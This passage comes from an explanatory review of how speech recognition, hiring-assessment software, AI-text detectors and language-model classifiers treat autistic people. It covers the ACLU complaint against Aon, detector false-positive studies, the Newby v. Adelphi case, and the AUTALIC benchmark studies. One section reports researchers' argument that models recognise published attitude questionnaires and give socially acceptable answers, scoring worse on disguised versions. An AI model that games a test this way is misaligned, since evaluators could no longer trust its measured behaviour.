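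Measures of *which* words a person used are at greater risk. Mao and Zhu warn that Whisper may under-represent pauses, repetitions and fillers, all of which interest clinicians. *Enabling automatic transcription of child-centered audio recordings from real-world environments* (2025) notes that developmental research needs the exact word forms and constructions people used. The paper's method selects the utterances that a recogniser is likely to get right, which reduces errors but could discard the most atypical speech. A transcript with standardised wording would also have lower surprisal than what the person said.

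Pronoun errors are particularly concerning because clinicians may note whether a child says "you" for "I". Harrington and colleagues found 17 places where the recogniser swapped one pronoun for another in an otherwise correct passage, such as "both of us" becoming "both of you". Such an error could add a false pronoun reversal to the transcript or hide a real one.

Proofreading may not catch these errors. In that study, 26.5% of substitutions made sense, sounded like the original and changed the meaning. Despite their extensive phonetic training, the researchers missed several errors in their first rounds of checking. In a pilot study they cite, fewer than half of the reviewers corrected wrong pronouns and place names.

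### Automated job interviews

Some employers use automatic transcripts to score job applicants. In May 2024, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a US civil rights organisation, asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to investigate the consulting firm Aon over its hiring tests. The ACLU's *Complaint and Request for Investigation, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2024) describes vidAssess-AI, a video interview product. Candidates record answers to set questions, and an IBM speech-to-text service transcribes them. A version of BERT then marks phrases as positive or negative signs of traits such as "Liveliness" and "Awareness", which come from Aon's personality questionnaire, ADEPT-15.

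The ACLU alleges two separate kinds of harm. First, it says the assessments measure traits that overlap with the characteristics clinicians use to diagnose autism. Its client, an autistic applicant, recalled the questionnaire statement "I have difficulty determining how someone feels by looking at their face", and the complaint lists it alongside similar items from autism screening tests. If this allegation is right, perfect transcription would not prevent this harm. Second, the ACLU alleges that errors in transcription and in the language model's scoring make the discrimination worse.

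The evidence for the second allegation is indirect. The complaint cites a 2020 study in which an IBM recogniser's error rate for Black speakers was about twice that for white speakers, though the ACLU acknowledges that Aon may use a different version. The complaint also cites research on people with speech disabilities and people whose first language is not English. It includes no error rate for autistic speakers and no vidAssess-AI scores for autistic candidates. A transcription error could turn a good answer into a bad one. In one of Harrington and colleagues' examples, "I did look at that" was transcribed as "I didn't look at that". It is unknown whether this happens more often to autistic candidates.

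The complaint cites Aon's own test of ADEPT-15's reliability. People took the questionnaire twice, two weeks apart, and their two "Awareness" scores had a reliability coefficient of only 0.44, where 1 would mean perfect consistency. An Aon blog post had advised employers not to buy tests with a coefficient below 0.7. The low reliability affects everyone who takes the questionnaire, and doesn't show that autistic people score lower.

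Aon said in its marketing that vidAssess-AI could "minimize human bias" and that ADEPT-15 was designed to keep differences by disability and other characteristics minimal. It also cited a case study in which candidates who reported disabilities passed at a similar rate to those who did not. According to the ACLU, the only step to address disability described in ADEPT-15's technical documentation was having outside lawyers review the test's statements, and the examples given concerned words such as "seeing" and "hearing".

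The FTC does not appear to have announced any action on the complaint. An autistic applicant sued Aon and the employer MarketStar in December 2025, after the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission dismissed his charge and notified him of his right to sue. He seeks to represent other applicants too, but the *2025 Complaint against AON and MarketStar* (2025) concerns ADEPT-15 and a memory test, not the video interviews. No ruling on its claims is known. In October 2026 the ACLU (2026) filed a complaint in California against another vendor, Criteria Corporation. That complaint mainly concerns a test of reading facial expressions, but it also alleges that AI video interview tools can perform worse for disabled applicants.

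## AI-text detectors and autistic writers

Clinical researchers treat high surprisal as a possible sign of illness, whereas many AI-text detectors treat low surprisal as evidence that a language model wrote the text. Teachers, editors and admissions offices use these detectors to find AI-written work, and a false positive can lead to an accusation of cheating. Bloomberg's *Do AI Detectors Work?* lists neurodivergent students among those most likely to be falsely accused, along with non-native speakers of English and people who write in a plain, mechanical style. It bases this on the opinions of students, academics and AI developers. Only one study seems to have compared false positives for autistic and other writers on a large scale, and it used a detector from 2019.

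### How detectors work

The simplest detectors run a text through a language model and average the surprisal of its words. Chatbots tend to choose probable words, so their text usually gets a low average. Turnitin, whose detector many universities use, describes AI writing as "a little too probable". The developer sets a cutoff, and the program flags any text whose average falls below it as AI-written. Suppose the cutoff is 4 bits per word. A student who relies on stock phrases and regular sentences might write an essay that averages 3.5 bits, and the program would flag it.

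Text that a language model was trained on causes a similar problem. In NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026), the computer scientist Chris Callison-Burch explains that such text is unusually predictable to the model. That could be why one detector rated a passage from Janelle Shane's 2019 book about AI as machine-written with 98.7% confidence.

Some newer detectors account for how predictable any text would be in the same context. Binoculars divides the average surprisal of a text's words by a baseline, the average surprisal one language model assigns to the words another model would be likely to choose in the same places. With invented numbers, a person's plain instructions might average 3 bits per word against a baseline of 3, a ratio of 1. A chatbot's essay might also average 3 bits but have a baseline of 4, a ratio of 0.75. A detector that used only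 the average surprisal would treat the two texts alike, but Binoculars could flag the essay and pass the instructions.

Other detectors are classifiers trained on texts labelled as written by people or by language models. OpenAI built its 2019 detector by fine-tuning RoBERTa, a masked-word model similar to BERT, on GPT-2's output and web pages from GPT-2's training corpus. Like the classifiers for autism, it can use any difference between the two collections, such as formality or punctuation, and it may misjudge human writing that differs from its human examples.

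Results vary greatly with the detection method. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) tested 13 freely available detectors on academic manuscripts by non-native English writers, before and after professional editing. The table gives results for five detectors on manuscripts from 2018 to 2022, which people almost certainly wrote without a chatbot.

| Detector | Method | Originals flagged | Edited versions flagged |
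|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | Average predictability | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | Predictability, adjusted | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| Binoculars | Predictability under two models | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| MAGE | Trained classifier | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| RoBERTa (2019) | Trained classifier | 93.1% | 93.9% |

A detector that flags nearly everything probably has a cutoff unsuited to academic prose. The effect of editing is more informative, because the same corrections made Fast-DetectGPT flag more manuscripts and MAGE flag fewer. A style that one detector flags may pass another, so a result for autistic writers with one detector may not hold for others.

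### Non-native English writers

Much of the concern that detectors mistake predictable human writing for AI text goes back to Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023), in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*. They ran seven detectors on 91 essays written for TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers, and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors flagged 61% of the TOEFL essays and 5% of the American ones. Of the 91 TOEFL essays, 89 were flagged by at least one detector and 18 by all seven. Those 18 had lower perplexity than the others, meaning their wording was more predictable to a language model.

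To test whether word choice was responsible, the researchers asked ChatGPT to make the TOEFL essays sound more like a native speaker's. Perplexity rose, and the average rate at which detectors flagged the essays as AI-written fell to 12%. This result is hard to dismiss, because adding AI-written wording made the detectors less likely to flag the essays. When the researchers asked ChatGPT to simplify the American essays, perplexity fell and the rate rose to 57%. That is weaker evidence, since ChatGPT had rewritten those essays and the detectors may have been partly right.

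Turnitin replied in 2023 that the TOEFL essays were all under 150 words and that its own detector, which Liang and colleagues had not tested, required 300. It then tested that detector on up to 2,000 texts each from native and non-native writers, and found no significant difference between the two groups among texts of at least 300 words. The gap was larger among shorter texts, which supports the concern about short pieces of writing.

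Later findings are more mixed. Stowe, Afanaseva and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Bias in Machine-generated Text Detection*, tested 16 detectors on 41,743 essays by American school students. Most of the detectors were more likely to flag essays by students who were still learning English. In four of them, the effect was statistically significant and large enough to matter, even after adjustment for perplexity and length. Several of the 16 scored no better than chance on a benchmark. In Czech, *Different Time, Different Language* (2026) found that non-native writers' essays were less predictable on average than native speakers', contrary to the premise that non-native writing is more predictable.

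At least one commercial detector seems to have nearly eliminated the problem for English learners. Pangram reports that its detector wrongly flagged eight of 25,021 learner texts (0.032%) as AI-written, and none of the 91 TOEFL essays. Neither Pangram nor Stowe and colleagues looked at autism in their tests.

### Posts from autism forums

Chambers and Kelley (2026), in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, tested the claim about autistic writers with Reddit posts. They took "likely-autistic" posts from 13 forums for autistic people, and "general-Reddit" posts from 12 forums with similarly long first-person stories and requests for advice. They kept one post per user and dropped any under 1,000 characters. They also removed posts about autistic relatives, and general posts that mentioned autism or whose authors had posted in the autism forums. They ran the remaining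 59,947 posts through OpenAI's 2019 detector, which estimates the probability that a text is AI-written, and counted a post as flagged if it scored above 0.5.

The detector flagged 1.9% of the likely-autistic posts and 1.5% of the general ones. The likely-autistic posts were much shorter on average, and it flagged short posts more often. Chambers and Kelley therefore repeated the test on the 33,216 posts longer than 300 words, cutting each to 300. The rates were then 1.7% and 1.2%.

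The odds ratios below come from regressions that adjusted for perplexity, word length, sentence length, variation in sentence length, and whether the post predated 2020. The first regression also adjusted for post length. The intervals were calculated from the published standard errors.

| Test | Likely-autistic writers flagged, per thousand | General writers flagged, per thousand | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
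|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posts of varying length | 19 | 15 | 1.25 | 1.09 to 1.42 |
| Posts cut to 300 words | 17 | 12 | 1.50 | 1.24 to 1.81 |

If every post was human-written, the detector wrongly flagged an extra four or five likely-autistic writers per thousand. Chambers and Kelley describe the odds ratios as a 25% and a 50% greater chance of a flag, which is fair because odds and probabilities are almost the same at rates this low, but the absolute increase is small. In a college of 10,000 students of whom 3% were autistic, the second pair of rates would produce about 5 false accusations against autistic students and 116 against everyone else for each essay assigned.

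The data don't support the obvious explanation for the gap, that autistic people write more predictably. Average perplexity was about the same in both groups, and if anything slightly higher in the likely-autistic posts. The same was true of "burstiness", the variation in sentence length, which tends to be low in AI-written text. The unadjusted rates give odds ratios of about 1.27 and 1.42, close to the adjusted ones, so controlling for perplexity and the other measures hardly changed the gap. In the 300-word test, perplexity had no significant relationship with the detector's score.

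OpenAI's detector is a trained classifier and doesn't calculate perplexity, so it may have responded to some feature that Chambers and Kelley didn't measure, such as particular phrases or a formal tone. They suggest comparing which words and constructions are common in each set of posts.

Detectors flag extreme scores, so two groups with the same average score can still be flagged at different rates. Suppose the score depended on a feature of style that followed a bell curve with the same average in both groups. If the cutoff flagged 12 writers per thousand in one group, it would flag 17 per thousand in a group whose spread was only about 6% wider. In the study of Cantonese speakers in Hong Kong, the spread of unconventional wording differed between groups by far more than 6%. Autistic writers might therefore get more false flags because their writing varies more, rather than because they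 typically write like a machine.

### Whether autism explains the difference

Chambers and Kelley inferred who was autistic from the forum each person posted in, so they could not separate an effect of the author from an effect of the forum. They suspect that the true gap is larger than the one they measured, because placing some authors in the wrong group shrinks the measured gap. If 20% of the likely-autistic posts came from non-autistic people and 3% of the general posts came from autistic people, a true gap of 6.5 per thousand would be measured as 5.

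That argument works only if the forum itself has no effect on the score. A detector might flag posts about diagnosis or sensory overload more often, whoever wrote them. The researchers removed general-forum posts by people who had also posted in autism forums, but those posts would have made a useful test. If the detector flagged them more often than other posts in the same general forums, topic would be a much less likely explanation.

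The intervals in the table are probably also too narrow, because posts in the same forum share subjects, rules and writing habits, and the regressions had no term for the individual forum. Adding a term for each of the 25 forums could make the results far less certain, as adding a speaker intercept did in the BERT study.

Some of the posts may have been AI-written, since the collection runs to 2024. If chatbots had written most of the flagged posts, the rate of flags should have been higher from 2020 onwards. It was not significantly different in the first test and was lower in the second, with an odds ratio of 0.81. Chambers and Kelley point out that a detector built for GPT-2 might miss text from newer models. They did not report the gap for older posts alone, which would have shown whether AI-written posts explain it, though few of the autism forums appear in the older archive.

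Detector results on casual posts are also a poor guide to results on essays. The detector flagged fewer than 2% of the Reddit posts, while a detector from the same 2019 release flagged 93% of the manuscripts in Park and colleagues' study. Neither rate shows how often these detectors would flag a student's coursework. The Reddit study is reasonable evidence that one old detector treated posts from two sets of forums slightly differently, and weaker evidence that autism was the reason.

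### Current detectors

No published study appears to have compared how a detector in use in 2026 scores writing by autistic and non-autistic people. Turnitin does not train specifically on text by neurodivergent students and does not have the medical histories it would need to check its results for them, according to a copy of the Bloomberg article in the AI Incident Database.

Tests on students in general suggest that the best detectors now make few false accusations. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) ran GPTZero and Pangram on essays from applicants to an American master's programme. Each applicant wrote five essays of 250 to 500 words. The table gives the lowest and highest yearly false-positive rates for 2020 to 2022, when the applicants had little or no access to ChatGPT.

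| Detector and labels counted as AI | Essays flagged | Applicants with at least one flag |
|---|---|---|
| GPTZero, "AI" with high confidence | 0.1 to 0.3% | 0.5 to 1.4% |
| GPTZero, "AI" or "mixed", any confidence | 1.0 to 1.6% | 4.7 to 6.8% |
| Pangram, "AI" | 0.0 to 0.1% | 0.2 to 0.5% |
| Pangram, "AI" or "mixed" | 1.4 to 2.8% | 6.3 to 11.9% |

Isley and colleagues found no sign of a higher false positive rate among international applicants. How an institution interprets the labels matters more than which of the two products it buys. An institution that treats "mixed" as proof of misconduct could wrongly accuse about one in twenty applicants, or more.

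The rates per applicant also suggest that most false flags in this sample had little to do with who the writer was. In 2020, GPTZero on its loosest setting flagged 1.4% of essays and 6.4% of applicants. The applicant figure would have been 6.8% if the flags had fallen at random, and only 1.4% if they had all fallen on a few people whose style always triggered the detector. Autistic applicants could still have had a moderately higher rate, because so small a group would barely affect the totals.

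Because the flags are nearly random, a writer's risk of being falsely flagged also grows with every submission. If the flags in the 300-word Reddit test were nearly random too, about 158 of every thousand likely-autistic writers would have had at least one false flag after ten texts, compared with 114 of every thousand others.

*Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports that Pangram flagged 64 to 80% of published abstracts after light AI editing, and GPTZero flagged 38 to 49%. An AI did edit these abstracts, so the flags are not strictly false positives. But a student who uses a permitted grammar tool could get the same score as one who had a chatbot write the whole essay. A study of 81 essays, described in Times Higher Education's *‘Inconsistent’ AI detection ‘should prompt assessment rethink’* (2026), suggests that Turnitin may also overstate minor AI use.

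### Newby v. Adelphi University

The best-documented accusation against an autistic student went to court in New York, in *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ* (Marber, 2026). Orion Newby, who has a diagnosis of Level 2 autism (the middle of three levels of support need), started at Adelphi University in August 2024 and joined Bridges, its support programme for autistic students and others with related conditions. That November he submitted a history essay on which a Bridges tutor had helped him. His professor, Micah Oelze, gave it zero and reported him for using AI. Turnitin had given the essay a score of 100%.

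*Who Wrote This?* (2026) points out that a percentage like that could mean either the probability that an AI wrote the text or the share of the text that looks AI-written. Turnitin's score estimates the share, so 100% did not mean that an AI had certainly written the essay. Newby's parents ran the essay through two other detectors, ZeroGPT and Grammarly's, and both put the chance of AI authorship at 0%. Detectors can flag human writing or miss AI writing, so conflicting scores like these can't establish who wrote an essay.

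Oelze had other grounds. According to Newsday, which covered the case from court papers, he wrote that he did not treat the score as conclusive. He thought the essay was too advanced for a first-year student and objected that it cited works he had not assigned and lacked details he had required. He also said that Newby had admitted using Grammarly. Newby denied this and said he had told Oelze that his tutors had helped him with grammar.

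Newby attributed the essay's style to his learning and neurological disabilities and to the tutoring he receives for them. His mother told Newsday that he also has language and auditory processing disorders and ADHD, and that he and his tutors go over his essays sentence by sentence. The lawsuit alleged that Adelphi had not considered how his disabilities might affect the "voice" of his writing.

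Adelphi ordered Newby to attend a plagiarism workshop and rejected his appeal. A second offence could have led to expulsion. He sued in July 2025, and on 28 January 2026 Justice Randy Sue Marber ruled for him in the Supreme Court of Nassau County, a state trial court. New York courts give private universities wide discretion over discipline and ask only whether the university acted arbitrarily or failed to substantially follow its own rules.

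Marber found against Adelphi on both counts. After Adelphi's finding, Oelze had emailed Newby to say he had expected the integrity office to reach its own decision, and had advised him to repeat that AI did not write the essay. In Marber's view, the email undermined the accusation, which left the finding "without valid basis and devoid of reason". Adelphi had also denied Newby an adviser of his choice and ignored the results from the other two detectors, and the official who made the original finding had ruled on the appeal. Marber annulled the finding and ordered Adelphi to clear Newby's record. Newsday reports that his family spent a six-figure sum on legal costs.

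The decision concerns Adelphi's procedure and evidence. Marber did not rule on Turnitin's accuracy or find that the university had discriminated against Newby because of his disability. The case also does not show that autism caused the flag. Intensive tutoring could have made his prose more polished than is usual for a first-year student, his other conditions could have affected it, or the score could have been a false positive of the kind that all sorts of writers get. Distinguishing between these explanations would require testing many essays by autistic students, written with and without a tutor's help.

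The risk would remain without the software, because Oelze also relied on his own sense of how students write. In Isley and colleagues' experiment, admissions officers read essays, half of which GPTZero had classed as AI-written. When the officers thought an essay was more likely than not to be AI-written, GPTZero had classed it that way only 68% of the time. Chambers and Kelley mention another admissions officer whose criteria for spotting AI closely resembled published descriptions of autistic storytelling.

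In England and Wales, the ombudsman for student complaints has told universities to consider whether detectors might be biased against disabled students. Times Higher Education's *Students win plagiarism appeals over generative AI detection tool* reports that the guidance came out in July 2025 with summaries of six complaints. One was from an autistic student who received a mark of zero after a disciplinary panel decided they had used AI.

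## Recognising anti-autistic language and rewriting posts in an autistic voice

Many websites use classifiers to find hostile posts. These programs can misjudge autistic people's posts about autism, because some words that autistic people use among themselves would be insulting from an outsider. Researchers at the University of California, San Diego and Cardiff University tested whether language models can tell the two uses apart. In a companion study, models rewrote such posts in an autistic and a non-autistic voice, and the rewrites were poor. The researchers blame post-training for this, whereas Liu and colleagues blamed the pretraining text for BERT's mistakes. The models in the San Diego and Cardiff studies have at most 20 billion parameters, and all are far less capable than the leading models of December 2026.

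### The AUTALIC sentences

Rizvi, Strickland and colleagues (2024) collected 2,400 English sentences from Reddit for *AUTALIC* by searching for terms such as "ASD", "aspergers", "neurotyp*" and several insults. About half the sentences contain a word beginning with "autis". The researchers also kept the sentence after each one and the sentence before it, if there was one.

AUTALIC is therefore a collection of talk *about* autism, and the researchers did not establish which of the writers were autistic. Its sentences come from 192 forums. Four of the five forums that supplied the most sentences are for autistic people or about autism, but those four account for only 265 sentences, or 11%. The other is r/AmITheAsshole, where people ask strangers to judge their behaviour.

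Nine undergraduate volunteers labelled the sentences, with three volunteers assigned to each sentence. At least three of the nine described themselves as neurodivergent, a term that covers autism, ADHD and other conditions. Before labelling, the volunteers attended an orientation on the history of prejudice against autistic people, which presented autism as a natural human difference and criticised the medical view of it as a deficit. They could label a sentence "ableist", "not ableist" or "needs more context". The researchers followed the Center for Disability Rights in defining ableism as beliefs or practices that devalue and discriminate against disabled people, often on the assumption that they need to be "fixed".

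Annotators labelled 242 sentences (10%) as ableist by majority vote. Their agreement was low, with an average Fleiss's kappa of 0.25, where 0 is chance level. Given how often they used each label, that means two annotators agreed on roughly 82% of sentences, compared with about 76% by chance.

The researchers looked at 100 of the most disputed sentences and found medical terms or stereotypes in 48. In one, the writer says that autistic people "still have to learn basic etiquette". An annotator objected that nobody expects non-autistic people to learn autistic ways of relating. Whether that sentence is prejudiced or just practical advice depends largely on whether one sees autistic communication as impaired or as different, and the orientation already favoured one of these views.

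Rizvi and colleagues then asked four language models the same question in three wordings, such as "Is this sentence anti-autistic?". They repeated the test with definitions and examples from the annotators' orientation. The table gives the lowest and highest F1 across the three wordings.

| Model | Question only | With definitions and examples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 0.09 to 0.15 | 0.11 to 0.14 |
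| Gemma 2 | 0.19 to 0.33 | 0.24 to 0.34 |
| Mistral | 0.27 to 0.34 | 0.24 to 0.34 |
| DeepSeek | 0.57 to 0.59 | 0.55 to 0.56 |

If these scores are for the ableist label alone, Llama 3 did worse than a program that flagged every sentence, which would score 0.18. The examples made little difference.

BERT's F1 was 0.43 before fine-tuning and 0.90 after fine-tuning on 80% of the sentences. The 0.43 is weak evidence of what BERT had learned from its pretraining text, because the layer that chooses a label is normally untrained until fine-tuning starts. The 0.90 is surprisingly high for labels that the annotators disputed, and it conflicts with the researchers' later comment that the fine-tuned BERT had a high false positive rate. So few of the test sentences were ableist that an F1 of 0.90 on that label would mean BERT wrongly flagged at most 2 or 3% of the others. The 0.90 may instead be an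 average over both labels, weighted by how common they are. A program that never flagged anything would score 0.85 on that measure, so fine-tuning would have achieved much less than it seems.

### Words that change meaning with the speaker

Some autistic people call themselves "Aspies", from Asperger's syndrome, but outsiders can use the word as an insult, and some autistic people dislike it whoever says it. A reader therefore has to work out who is using it, to whom, and with what intent. The surrounding sentences sometimes show this, but often the only clue is the forum or the writer's earlier posts, which the models in these studies did not receive.

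Small changes in wording also matter. The annotators' orientation contrasted "I am not autistic", which states a fact, with "At least I am not autistic", which implies that being autistic would be shameful.

The models frequently missed such distinctions. Rizvi and colleagues examined sentences on which the annotators were unanimous but the models disagreed with them. Llama 3 called 42 of these ableist when no annotator had, and 29 of the 42 came from discussions among autistic people. The other models made most of the same mistakes. In one example, the writer said that an organisation had done enormous harm, reported its view that autistic people are broken, and then rejected that view. The models still flagged the sentence reporting the view. Because the researchers chose these cases for the disagreement, the cases show how models go wrong but not how often.

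*Beyond Keywords* found the same tendency in four models with seven to nine billion parameters, which flagged "aspie" and "autie" even when the writer was plainly describing themselves. The models also handled figurative language poorly. One writer compared talking to non-autistic people to playing chess with a colour they could not see. Gemma 2 treated this as a harmless figure of speech, but DeepSeek treated it as objectionable because it "normalizes autism".

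The models also made the opposite error, labelling sentences that described autism as a deficit or illness as harmless, even after they had received 58 examples that people had labelled anti-autistic. This is weaker evidence of misunderstanding than the mistakes about "aspie". Clinicians routinely call autism a disorder, so a model may have understood such a sentence and still labelled it differently from the annotators. The "aspie" mistakes are stronger evidence because treating a person's name for themselves as an attack on them is a misreading on any view of autism.

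Some of the models' errors came from a lack of background knowledge. One Reddit user asked whether "autism speak" had been good "back in the day", meaning Autism Speaks, an American charity that many autistic people distrust. Mistral NeMo, a model with 12 billion parameters, misread this as a remark about how autistic people talk. DeepSeek-R1 flagged an affectionate story about a mother who still denied her child's autism as anti-autistic because it mentioned the denial. Both examples come from a comparison of the models with two autistic annotators on only 15 sentences, and the annotators disagreed with each other on three of them.

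None of these studies examined how words such as "aspie" were used in the pretraining corpus, so they do not show that the corpus caused the errors. A model might have learned the word mostly from hostile posts, or it might have seen plenty of friendly ones and then learned in post-training to treat any word that could offend as suspect.

### Giving more weight to autistic and accepting annotators

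If most annotators are not autistic, a majority vote could override the judgement of those who are. In *Annotator Positionality as Signal*, Rizvi, Strickland and colleagues (2026) tried to correct this by weighting their nine annotators. Each annotator took a questionnaire on autistic traits, a questionnaire on attitudes to autistic people, and a reaction-time test of unconscious bias. The researchers scaled each result from 0 to 1, reversed the bias test so that higher meant less biased, and averaged the results into a "trust score". Three annotators counted as autistic by the researchers' cutoff on the traits questionnaire.

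They divided each annotator's trust score by the average for that annotator's team, to give a weight $W_i$. With $y_i$ as 1 for "ableist" and 0 otherwise, the score for a sentence was:

$$\hat{y} = \frac{\sum_i W_i \, y_i}{\sum_i W_i}$$

A sentence counted as ableist if its score was above 0.5.

This weighting can hardly alter any labels. The weights run from 0.881 to 1.168 and average 1 within each team. In a team of three, as in AUTALIC, one annotator voting alone can therefore produce a score of at most 1.168 ÷ 3, or 0.39, while two who agree produce at least 0.61. The weighted vote gives the same answer as an ordinary majority whenever all three have said yes or no. It could differ only if a label was missing, or if "needs more context" counted as something other than a no.

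The measured effect was correspondingly small. The researchers tested eight models with seven prompts each and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance. Kappa was lower against the weighted labels in 84% of the 56 combinations, but by only 0.012 on average, and the models' ranking barely changed. Rizvi and colleagues acknowledge that the shift is small and interpret it as a sign that majority voting underweights autistic and accepting annotators. Under their formula, though, an autistic annotator could not have outvoted two others, so the shift probably comes more from how they handled missing or uncertain labels.

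When the models were told to answer as an autistic person, their average kappa was 0.11 with the most reliable annotators and 0.11 with the least biased ones. This is close to chance agreement, even though the benchmark was meant to favour these annotators' judgement. The annotators with high autistic-trait scores did not agree much with each other either, with a kappa of 0.21, so no model could have matched all of them.

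One of the seven prompts instructed the model to work out whether the speaker was an insider, look for sarcasm, and watch for reclaimed terms such as "Aspie". Keyword matching was still the main cause of the errors the researchers sampled, whichever prompt they used. Instructions to consider context were therefore not enough to prevent these errors. The models may have been too small to follow such instructions.

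The researchers also gave twelve models the attitude and trait questionnaires, first as published and then in a disguised version that reworded and reordered the items, reversed some, and added statements such as "I am a dishwasher". The models expressed more negative attitudes to autistic people in the disguised version. Rizvi and colleagues argue that models recognise the published test and give the acceptable answers. That may be right, but reversed and reworded items are also harder to follow, and a small model that loses track of what it is agreeing with will look less accepting than it did on the original.

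### The same sentence in two voices

The companion study, *Algorithmic Fragility and Persona Bias in LLM-Generated Autistic Communication* (May 2026), had ten models of 135 million to 20 billion parameters rewrite sentences from AUTALIC in an autistic and in a non-autistic voice. For the autistic version, the model had to keep the meaning but write as an autistic person talking to other autistic people. This produced 13,274 valid pairs of rewrites.

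They compared each rewrite with the original using ROUGE-1 and cosine similarity. ROUGE-1 measures how many individual words two texts share, from 0 for none to 1 for all. For cosine similarity, which is meant to capture meaning, a separate model turns each text into a list of numbers, and the score is higher the more closely the two lists match.

The autistic rewrites shared fewer words with the originals than those in the other voice, by 0.019 on the ROUGE-1 scale, which is less than half a word in a 20-word sentence. The two voices did not differ significantly in similarity of meaning (p = 0.22), and with so many pairs any real difference on that measure must be very small.

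The p-value for word overlap was about 4 × 10⁻²⁰, mostly because there were so many pairs. By a rough calculation, it corresponds to a small difference of 0.08 standard deviations. The p-value is also too low if the test treated every pair as independent, because AUTALIC has only 2,400 target sentences and each must appear at least five times on average, rewritten by different models.

Lower overlap isn't obviously worse, either, because a model that copied the sentence unchanged would get a perfect score. The researchers note that the smallest models that followed the instructions produced the most faithful autistic rewrites and the largest model produced the least faithful, but this may be because small models copy more.

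The gap is even harder to interpret because AUTALIC does not record who wrote each sentence, which is needed to tell a distorted rewrite from a good one. If an autistic person wrote the original in an autism forum, the ideal autistic rewrite would leave it alone and the non-autistic one would change it. If the original was an outsider's insult, the autistic version should change it a great deal, because an autistic person talking to other autistic people would be unlikely to put it that way.

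For the same reason, the scores can't show whether any rewrite sounded autistic. The researchers acknowledge that testing this would take autistic readers to judge the results, or a set of sentences by known autistic writers.

They also report that most models produced nearly identical text for both voices. Some models did score high on similarity, but the average between a model's two versions was 0.66, which is too low to call nearly identical. Some resemblance is inevitable because both versions have to keep the meaning of the same short sentence. The findings about Cantonese speakers suggest that most of an autistic person's sentences may be quite conventional, so a model that changes little could be more accurate than one that makes every line blunt or pedantic.

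### Three kinds of failed rewrite

Gemma 3 and the larger DeepSeek-R1 often produced text about the task instead of a rewrite, such as a statement that a rewritten version would follow or a description of how they would portray an autistic voice. The words added most often in the autistic-voice outputs included "sentence", "rewritten", "reasoning" and "okay".

Dolphin Mistral made up new content instead of transforming the sentence. The overlap and similarity scores did not show this, and the researchers discovered it only by examining the text. SmolLM2, the smallest model, went further and produced a comment about "a more extreme case of anti-Semitism" instead of a rewrite.

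The last kind of failure supposedly affects the autistic voice in particular. The researchers describe Mistral NeMo's non-autistic rewrites as "coherent", which implies that its autistic ones were not. But they also report a similarity of 0.859 for this model. If that figure compares its two versions, it is hard to see how only one could be coherent.

The instructions may have caused some of these failures. The prompt asked each model to explain its reasoning briefly and to save its sentences and reasoning in an Excel file. A model that only produces text can't save a file, but it can write about doing so, and "file" and "excel" were among the added words. The researchers accept that they cannot separate commentary caused by the prompt from commentary caused by training. If a script scored the commentary instead of the sentence beneath it, a formatting error would look like a failure to understand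 autistic people.

Language models also did much of the grading. Three of them (Magistral, Phi-4 Reasoning and OpenThinker) read the rewrites, grouped them into categories and estimated how common each pattern was. Magistral then merged the results. In the part of the analysis that produced the percentages, the graders' instructions attributed the accompanying explanations to a human annotator, although the models under test had written them. The graders also used different categories, and only OpenThinker had one for ableism built into institutions.

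The researchers warn that the graders may share the biases under investigation, and evidence from hate speech detection supports this. In *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026), a language model agreed with human labels 86.4% of the time, and in 748 of the 1,066 disagreements it labelled text hateful when people had not. Its accuracy varied with the group the text was about, with an F1 score of 0.96 for texts about Christians and 0.75 for those about Asian people. Grading can therefore be poor for one group even when overall agreement is high, and nobody measured how well the three graders recognise autistic writing.

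### Post-training as a rival explanation

The researchers conclude that post-training causes the distortion. They argue that a model adjusted towards what most raters prefer and consider safe learns to portray minorities in ways the majority finds comfortable, which are more stereotyped and less faithful. The premise is reasonable. *label from Somewhere* (Arzberger et al., 2026) points out that developers routinely treat annotators as interchangeable, although people's backgrounds influence what they consider fair or harmful. If few raters are autistic, or if all raters' votes are pooled, the model learns little about what autistic people prefer.

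Raters' judgements in post-training could bias even a model that predicts autistic writing perfectly well. Suppose that after pretraining, a model asked for an autistic voice would write a dry in-joke 30% of the time, and that raters who don't get the joke keep marking it down. Post-training might reduce the rate to 1%. The model would still recognise such a joke in someone else's post but would almost never write one. Adding autistic text to the pretraining corpus would then help little, because the model had already learned the pattern.

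The study can't show that this happened, because that would require comparing the same model before and after post-training. The researchers compared only finished models from different families, which differ in size, design and pretraining text as well as in post-training. They say that the failures follow the type of training rather than the size of the model, but their main example, GPT-OSS-Safeguard, is both the largest of the ten and one of the two built specifically for safety work. They also note in their list of models that they excluded its rewrites, along with SmolLM2's, for hallucinations or invalid output.

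The other safety model, Llama Guard 3, classifies text as safe or unsafe. If it rewrites badly in both voices, that is probably because it was not trained to rewrite text.

Dolphin Mistral counts against the explanation more directly. Its developer fine-tuned it to remove safety restrictions, so if safety training were the main cause, it should have been among the most faithful models, but it invented content. Supporters of the explanation could answer that it still went through other post-training, and that inventing content is a different fault from sanitising it, but that would mean the three failures don't have one cause.

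Post-training probably explains some of the failures, because it teaches assistants to introduce their answers with phrases such as "Here's a rewritten version", a habit that models don't have after pretraining alone. This habit doesn't depend on whether raters dislike autistic communication, and it should affect both voices. Only the small difference between the voices concerns autism specifically, and it might come from the wording of the prompt, since asking for an autistic person addressing other autistic people invites more comment on the task than asking for an ordinary voice does.

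The mistakes about Autism Speaks are better explained by a lack of knowledge than by too much caution. The researchers conclude that better prompts would not help because the knowledge is missing from the model. Models normally learn such facts in pretraining, and small models retain fewer of them. A leading model of December 2026 would very likely know the charity and would probably return a clean rewrite. The study included no such model, so it can't show whether one would write in a convincing autistic voice or fall back on the stereotypes that models use when advising autistic people.

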